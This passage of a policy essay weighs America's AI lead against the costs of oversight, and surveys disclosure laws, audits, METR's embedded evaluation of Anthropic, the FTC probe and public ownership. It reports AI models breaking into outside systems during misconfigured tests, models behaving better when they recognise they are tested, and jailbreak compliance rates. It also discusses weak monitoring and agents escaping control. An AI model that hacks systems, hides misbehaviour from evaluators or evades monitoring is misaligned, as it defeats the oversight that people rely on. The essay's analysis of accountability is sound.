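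Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is different because it would stop a much stronger model from helping to build the next one, so the delays can accumulate. Suppose a developer would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months. If all research stopped for 90 days after each one, the developer would be about eight months behind its original schedule after two years. If research continued at half speed during each wait, the developer would be about five months behind. Either delay is longer than the lead Raschka measured. But the calculation again assumes that Chinese developers neither wait nor depend on American progress.

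According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei accepts this limit and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. The paper on 2028 describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because the government has tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. A 90-day wait would use between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published by AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, also argues that there is room to slow down, but it calls for the government to work seriously on getting China to show restraint too.

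Astral Codex Ten considers rules for those who use AI a greater danger to American competitiveness than rules for developers, because China hopes to make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Under Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, an employer or hospital that used AI for important decisions would have to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A large developer can absorb a fixed cost, but a school or small business may decide not to use AI.

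| Type of rule | What it mainly slows | Rough cost in lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, tests and incident reports | Staff time | 4 days, if it adds 1% to costs |
| The same, with outside audits | Staff time and some compute | 8 days, if it adds 2% |
| A 90-day wait before release | Sales and public use | Up to 90 days, without accumulating |
| A 90-day wait before a model helps to build the next | Research | About 5–8 months after two years |
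| Yearly assessments by organisations that use AI | Adoption | Unknown |

Rules that protect users can also encourage adoption. Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter that in about 2023 called the choice between regulating and competing a false dilemma, gives the example of American credit cards. In 1974, Congress limited how much a cardholder could lose to fraud. More people trusted the cards, and payment companies now had to bear the losses. The systems they went on to build to detect suspicious purchases were one of the first commercial uses of neural networks.

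### What earlier regulation did to investment

These sums leave out how investors might react. A rule that costs little to obey could still deter them, and there is good evidence from other industries that regulation can reduce investment and innovation.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared funding for technology start-ups in the European Union and the United States before and after the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American start-ups, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. If both changes applied to all deals, total funding would fall by about half.

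If American spending on AI compute fell by half and stayed there, a lead of seven to one would eventually shrink to 3.5 to one, a loss of about nine months of growth. But frontier safety rules would probably have a much smaller effect, for several reasons. The GDPR covered almost every company that handled personal data, including tiny ones, while frontier rules mostly cover a few rich developers. The study measured only the first few months, when investors were least sure what the law meant. And if some investors moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison would count it twice, as a European loss and an American gain, and so exaggerate the damage in Europe.

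A country that regulates alone still risks losing investment. American investors could move money from a state or country with strict rules to one with lax rules, but moving it to Chinese AI companies would be harder because the US government restricts such investment.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found an even larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The law applied to any app with European users, so they had no unaffected group for comparison and relied mainly on the timing. Other changes to the app store around that time could explain some of the fall.

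Their result is most relevant to small companies that build products on top of AI models. A student may abandon a free app to avoid a day of legal work, but OpenAI won't abandon a model that earns billions. The loss of small products can still matter, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third.

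Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour law, which imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. They combined company records with patents and found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. A firm with 49 employees has less reason to invent something if the resulting growth would bring new duties. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the threshold increased their innovation less than other firms. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules worked like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation in the French economy by about 5.4%.

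A frontier rule with a revenue threshold could have the same effect on a company earning $490 million a year, just below the $500 million line in SB 53. But it gives Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in a single quarter, no reason to stay small. Even if the French estimate applied to all American AI progress, the country would fall about 20 days further behind its original schedule each year. That delay matters, but at that rate a 93-day lead would last more than four years. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced minor improvements but not major inventions, which makes the estimate less worrying for frontier research.

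These studies show that regulation can have costs well beyond what firms spend on compliance, especially for small firms. None of them measured how much people gained from better privacy or safer jobs, so they cannot show that the laws were a mistake.

Evidence from AI itself is thinner. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and it continued to rise after California enacted SB 53 in 2025. This is weak evidence that the law did no harm, since investors were putting large sums into the whole industry and the spending might have grown faster without it. China offers another rough test. A regulatory campaign against its technology companies in 2021 wiped about $1 trillion from their market value, according to Navigating AI Risks, and its government has imposed strict rules on AI content since 2023. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, though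 they might be closer without those rules.

### What winning would mean

Anthropic's paper gives serious reasons to think that losing the lead would be worse than weak oversight, although it does not draw that conclusion. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities.

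The military argument is similar. According to the paper, China's armed forces use DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and a government could start using a new capability within weeks. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else knew about them.

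Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful at the frontier. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In tests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would profit from restrictions on them, but the American government ran those tests.

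This case for having a lead doesn't justify leaving developers unaccountable. Anthropic warns that a very close race would make governments reluctant to pass safety rules, and says a larger lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set them. A country that never used that room for oversight would lose one of the main benefits of being ahead. The paper also argues that responsibility for the technology should rest with elected governments. An American government doesn't really have that responsibility if it can't question or overrule its own developers, even if those developers are far ahead.

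Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, objects that politicians rarely explain what a country would win. The United States could have the best model while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress. Anthropic says the word "race" misleadingly suggests a finish line. It divides the competition into model intelligence, use at home, sales abroad and political stability, and considers intelligence the most important.

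Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. A cyber weapon that defeats every American defence would give such a lead, but a slightly better score on a general benchmark wouldn't. On this view, a government should judge the harm of a delay by the specific military or economic ability it puts at risk. A 90-day delay might be dangerous for a model that finds software flaws if China were about to build one too, but harmless for a model that writes better advertisements.

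He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. If nobody can reliably control such a system, an American one could cause a disaster for both countries, and winning the race would only determine which country the disaster started in. Amodei's answer is that American companies are more likely than Chinese ones to prevent such a disaster. That may be true, but the public needs a way to check it.

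A very large lead might also be dangerous because it could provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to deter attacks and give the United States more influence over Chinese safety practices. There is little direct evidence for either prediction.

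Even someone who fears a Chinese lead more than an accident has to compare the probabilities. Oversight is worth its risk to the lead if:

cut in chance of disaster × harm from disaster > rise in chance of losing the lead × harm from losing it

Suppose a testing rule cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by 0.1 points. Rejecting the rule would be justified only if losing the lead were more than ten times as bad as the disaster. If a long delay cuts the chance of disaster by five points but raises the chance of losing the lead by ten, rejecting the delay would be justified if losing the lead were more than half as bad as the disaster. These probabilities are invented, and people who agreed on them could still disagree about which outcome was worse.

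## Disclosure, audits and approval before release

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Neither those states nor the federal government requires developers to pass an outside audit or get approval before releasing a model. Since August 2026, European Union regulators have had the power to test a model themselves and require a company to withdraw it. The most thorough known outside inspection in the United States is of Anthropic, which takes part voluntarily and decides how much of the evidence the public can see.

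| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and model reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with duties from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
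| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document and test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, hire licensed auditors | None yet |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

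At its latest quarterly rate of revenue, Anthropic would face a maximum EU fine of about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Who falls above the line

All the laws in the table spare small firms, mainly by counting training compute. A common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the American threshold of 10²⁶. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below it. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, so they would cover both models.

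| Hypothetical company | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | Duties under SB 53 | EU's strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a leading developer | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | All | Yes |
| B, a well-funded newcomer | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | Basic model reports and incident reports | Yes |
| C, a large software company | 9 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | None | Yes |
| D, a start-up adapting C's model | 10²⁴ of its own | $20 million | None | No |

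Company B does not have to publish a safety plan because its revenue is under $500 million, and California's civil penalties apply only to companies with revenue above that amount. The EU's duties do not apply to Company D because the European Commission generally counts a firm that adapts a model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so few start-ups will reach the American threshold soon. But if a dollar keeps buying 38% more computation each year, the same run will cost about $28 million in five years, so the threshold has to keep rising. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes every year. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials change the threshold by rule.

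The thresholds can also miss a strong model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, but V3 scored close to GPT-4o on tests of the time.

### Published safety plans

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow the plan, review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue the company for breaking the plan. Complying mostly takes staff time, since the leading developers already wrote such documents voluntarily.

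The weakness is that each company sets its own standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. He says the new document is weaker and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company can reasonably want flexibility, since a promise that is hard to change may turn out to be a bad one. But the law can also push a careful company to promise less, because only promises in the legal document carry a penalty.

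The EU sets more of the standard itself. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to test it, assess and reduce "systemic" risks and secure the model against theft, whatever the developer's own policy contains. The Commission can ask for the supporting documents and question the company about them. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the AI Act.

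### Incident reports

Companies set out their intentions in safety plans and report what went wrong to a public body. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

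What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because its definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer, but only under narrow conditions.

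A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look hard for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

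If each of those reviews cost ten cents, the second stage cost less than $1 million, so a company of this size could afford regular searches. A reporting law could require companies to run them and keep the records. The regulator would also need to see the records, because companies describe their own failures favorably. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back, according to Calvin.

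### Protection for employees who speak up

An AI company's staff may know about a danger that never reaches an official report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

SB 53 bars a company from punishing an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee can sue if the company does so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These rules cost a developer very little and cause no delay unless there is a problem.

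California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. Contractors and other employees, such as a salesperson who overhears something, must rely on other laws. New York's RAISE Act adds no protection beyond the state's general whistleblower law. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act.

Legal protection may not be enough for someone with most of their wealth in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after the press exposed them. Whistleblowing also depends on someone seeing the problem. According to Calvin, Claude already leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, and as that percentage grows, fewer people will be in a position to notice when something goes wrong.

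### Outside audits

An audit doesn't depend on anyone's courage. An outsider checks on a schedule whether the company's claims are true. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It calls for four layers of control:

1. Teams that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
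2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord's design resembles the way banks manage risk, but a signatory that ignores it faces no consequences. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI firms should police themselves. David Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility. Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reports.

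The FRONTIER Act would turn the third layer into law. All large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents. The largest would also have to hire federally licensed auditors to check continually how they govern, monitor and reduce their risks. Restrepo reports that an under secretary of commerce would write the rules and grant the licences. By the earlier estimate, a light regime, including audits, might add 2% to training costs, or about eight days.

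But each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as Facebook did. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. It chose PwC, which reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively. The period PwC reviewed began in early 2015, when Cambridge Analytica already held data on tens of millions of users, but the assessment did not mention this. An auditor can check a company's procedures honestly and still miss serious problems, and one that hopes to keep the client has less reason to look for them.

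### Embedded evaluators and what METR found

An embedded evaluator sees the work as it happens, instead of visiting twice a year. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It also says that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are taking part.

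METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports before, with less access. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The table compares four reviews from 2026.

| Month | Subject | What METR could see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Risk very low, but several supporting claims were weak |
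| May | AI that automates research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" |
| October | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | AI that automates research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

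The October review of Anthropic's risk report drew on evidence that readers of the public version could not see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but for a less comforting reason. They attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

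The review could not establish that the models were trustworthy. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect higher risk. Anthropic might therefore produce a similar report, with the same reassuring rating, for a later model that was dangerous. The reviewers ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

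Testing has limits too. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In March, METR (2026) warned that this could be hiding misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, and noted some minor bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also said it would have been less sure of its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone deciding whether to approve a release would not have that evidence.

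The two reviews of automated research came closer to a dispute with practical consequences. In May, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning behind the February report. In its August report, Anthropic treated a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign and judged that it had not happened yet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can't make Anthropic act on its view, and no regulator is responsible for deciding who is right.

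Giving evaluators greater access also left the public with less evidence to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern in a race. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. A public regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version, which would protect the company's secrets without requiring everyone to trust METR.

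Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted some scrutiny by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. The cost of such scrutiny is no obstacle. If each of the six evaluators at Anthropic earned $400,000 a year, about what the company advertises for junior staff, their salaries would total $2.4 million, which is what the company spends on compute in 32 minutes.

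### The FTC investigation

METR can review only what Anthropic agrees to share, but the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony without a company's consent. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

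This is the closest thing in the United States to full public accountability for a frontier developer, and it needed no new law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises strong safeguards and doesn't have them may be breaking a rule more than 80 years old. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, thinks the agency could use such powers much more aggressively against AI companies.

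The FTC's power is limited because it investigates after something has gone wrong, usually takes years, and in most cases can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It normally has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. A dangerous AI model could be several generations old by the time such a case ended. Companies under investigation also have to pay for lawyers and executives' time, and Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

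The investigation may also be open to political pressure. President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March 2025, and his advisers are hostile to Anthropic. Neither fact is evidence that the investigation is unjustified, but a company or its customers would have more reason to accept the result if the commission published its reasons and treated OpenAI the same way.

### Power to block a release

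In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues that disclosure is no longer enough and compares frontier models to aircraft. His proposal would require outside testing of every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

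The order Trump signed in June only asks companies to submit some models 30 days before release. The EU doesn't approve models in advance either, but the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, and can fine the company if it refuses. China's security assessments do come before release, but their main purpose is political control.

Approval would cost developers far more than disclosure or audits if it took long. The main loss would be revenue, since a developer could keep using a finished model for research while it waited. A one-quarter delay would cost Anthropic up to about $5.4 billion in revenue, according to the earlier estimate. A government could limit such losses by setting a deadline for its decision and by exempting models that are no more capable than ones it has already approved.

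A pre-release test would also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly fail 16 and miss 4. It would also fail 98 safe models, so only 14% of the models that failed would be dangerous. Dangerous models are probably rare, so even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. A failed test should therefore lead to closer examination before any ban.

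A power to block releases doesn't cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. In August, Anthropic's staff "heavily used" an unreleased model that was stronger than anything the company sold, according to SiliconANGLE. Blocking its release would not have reduced the risk of theft, or of the model misbehaving inside the company. SB 53 does cover internal use, but it leaves the decisions to the company. A large developer must explain in its safety plan how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and send California a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. A government also can't reverse the release of an open-weight model, because people will already have copied it.

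Aircraft certification also shows the danger of relying too heavily on a manufacturer when deciding whether to approve its product. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the power to stop an unsafe product, but it grounded the model, for 20 months, only after both crashes.

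### The capture objection

David Sacks fears a different kind of capture, in which a leading company uses safety rules to hold back its competitors. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he thought were hurting start-ups. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November 2026 proposals regulatory capture. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen made a broader version of the argument, warning that bad policy threatens small technology companies, which lack the political influence of large ones. Horowitz's firm invests in such companies and he helps to fund the campaign for lighter rules, so he has a financial interest too.

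High thresholds address much of this objection. A start-up that adapts someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, and in the example above even a newcomer whose training run costs about $170 million has only the lighter duties. The objection is stronger against approval before release. A company with many products can survive a 90-day wait, but a newcomer that spends $10 million a month and has one model to sell would need another $30 million to cover it. Firm deadlines for approval would help the newcomer more than they would help Anthropic.

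Critics can point to Anthropic's own lobbying. The company sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but replied that it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Both the draft bill and the company's stance on SB 53 matter, and legislators can judge each clause by whether it binds the company that proposed it. A duty to admit inspectors does, while a clause that makes it hard for the government to block a model protects large developers, whatever the reason for it.

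Cory Doctorow, a writer and campaigner against technology monopolies, argues in *The Internet Con* (2023) that regulatory capture follows from concentration. Five companies can agree on what to ask a government for far more easily than a hundred can, and they have plenty of money left over for lobbying. They also employ most of the people who understand the industry, so regulators hire from them. His remedy, which goes further than exempting small firms, is to break up corporate power and to prefer rules that outsiders can enforce without the company's help.

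On this view, how easily people can see violations of a law matters more than how many duties it contains. Anyone can tell whether a company missed a publication deadline, but judging whether its risk management was "adequate" takes a specialist with inside access. The most important questions about frontier models are of the second kind, so a regulator needs its own experts. It could reduce their dependence on the industry by paying them well and barring them from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave. Competition law might help in the long run, but breaking up the companies would not by itself show whether a model is safe.

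### Companies that police themselves

Dave Karpf argues that an industry can't regulate itself when so much money is at stake, an objection that would hold even if no start-up suffered. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere. But he argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and heavy fines back them up. He says evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices and earn a fifth of its staff's pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they won't be independent if Anthropic's investors pay them more. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it.

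While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate and that a warning threshold may have been crossed. Arthur Andersen gave Enron's investors no such warning. Preparing for METR's review also led Anthropic to discover a break-in that its own search had missed. But METR cannot compel any action, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

| Objection | Design choice that answers it | Where it exists |
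|---|---|---|
| Rules crush start-ups | Thresholds based on compute and revenue | SB 53, RAISE, EU, FRONTIER Act |
| Approval favours rich companies | Fixed deadlines and quick clearance for weaker models | No frontier law |
| A company can end the inspection | Access that the law requires | EU; the FTC in an investigation |
| A company chooses a friendly auditor | A regulator that assigns auditors and pays them from a levy | No frontier law |
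| A company hides inconvenient evidence | An unredacted copy for the regulator | EU, on request |
| Nothing follows from a bad finding | Large fines and power to withdraw a model | EU |
| Politicians use the power against a company they dislike | Limited grounds, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court | Partly in the EU |

The FRONTIER Act would meet Karpf's demand for government force, but it would leave developers to hire their own auditors. A levy on developers would fix this by funding government evaluators. American banks already pay for most of their federal supervision through fees, and New York's financial regulator charges the companies it oversees. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at its latest quarterly rate, enough for 100 evaluators at $400,000 each, with about $28 million left for equipment and tests. The federal Center for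 AI Standards and Innovation has $15 million to cover the entire industry.

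## Public funding, public ownership and public computing

A levy could pay for more inspectors, but a government can also influence AI developers without regulating them. It can attach conditions to land, electricity and loans, hold shares, tax very large profits or build its own computers. It has the most control over a company's behaviour when it attaches conditions to things the company can't easily get elsewhere. Shares can bring profits without that control, as the US government's stake in Intel does. Public computing programmes could support a lot of research and testing, but none announced so far could pay for a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

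### Help with strings attached

The US government's grant to the chipmaker Intel is an example of this kind of bargain. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States.

1. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to about $7.9 billion towards its American factories.
2. Intel would receive the money in stages, as each project reached agreed milestones. By August 2025 it had about $2.2 billion.
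3. In return, Intel accepted workforce requirements and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. It couldn't spend the money on dividends or on buying back its own shares. If a project earned more than a set amount, Intel would share some of the extra cash with the government.
4. If Intel missed a milestone, the government could hold back the next payment. If Intel broke other terms, the government might reclaim some or all of what it had already paid.

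The Trump administration then gave up much of this control over Intel's conduct in exchange for shares in the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 reports that the government paid the remaining $5.7 billion at once and dropped the milestones, the cash-sharing and any workforce requirements beyond those in law. The government kept the limits on foreign expansion and share buybacks, and Intel could still be required to repay the money.

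Something similar happened to conditions on AI data centres. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land to companies building frontier AI infrastructure. Some of the new capacity would go to small businesses and start-ups (Biden, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order*, 2025). Companies would also have to buy enough new clean power for their sites (PolicyRisk, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). Six months later, President Trump revoked the order and replaced it with one that told officials to find financial support for data centres, which could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives (Federal Register, 2025).

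Land and electricity probably give a government more leverage than money does. The leading developers can raise tens of billions of dollars privately, but they can't quickly buy a grid connection. A developer might accept inspectors and strict security to get a site with a grid connection next year.

The penalty has to be one that officials would use. Cutting off the electricity to a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs about $38 billion to build, would hurt lenders, customers and local workers, so a developer might not believe the threat. A daily fine is more credible because it punishes a breach without closing the site. Such a centre costs about $23 million a day, with the building cost spread over the life of the equipment. A hypothetical lease could charge $5 million for every day the developer kept testers out, and take the money from a deposit so that the government wouldn't have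 to sue.

Loan guarantees offer a smaller but still useful advantage. At the interest rates on Anthropic's chip debt, a federal guarantee on $30 billion could save the borrower $825 million a year, far more than outside testing would cost it. Taxpayers would carry the risk of default.

Government purchases give the government little influence over the largest developers. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic now earns that much in about a day. The government can also use its buying power to press developers to remove safeguards. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

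### What the government got with its Intel shares

The deal gave the government up to 433 million Intel shares, nearly 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had expected to receive as grants. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) puts the stake's value in July 2026 at about five times what the government paid, or roughly $44 billion.

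The shares give the government very little power over Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals except in narrow cases, such as a proposal that would harm Intel's relationship with the government. The government also has no board seat and no special right to information (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*). A stake like this adds almost nothing to public accountability as defined here, because the government gained no right to question Intel or overrule it.

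One part of the deal gives Intel a strong reason to keep control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240 million Intel shares at $20 each. If Intel's shares then traded at $100, the government would gain about $19 billion at the other shareholders' expense. A similar clause could discourage an AI developer from selling control to a foreign buyer or moving its models abroad.

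Unlike an ordinary minority stake, a golden share gives a government power over certain decisions but no share of the profits. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. It lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model that had failed a safety test. It would cost the public nothing and give the government no financial interest in a quick release. But a president could also use the veto to punish a company for political reasons.

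The government's stake in Intel was part of a much larger change in policy. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, count 30 announced government investments worth $26.7 billion across four agencies. No single law authorises all of them. A lawsuit over the Intel stake argues that only Congress can let the government become part-owner of a listed company.

### Proposals for the public to own part of AI

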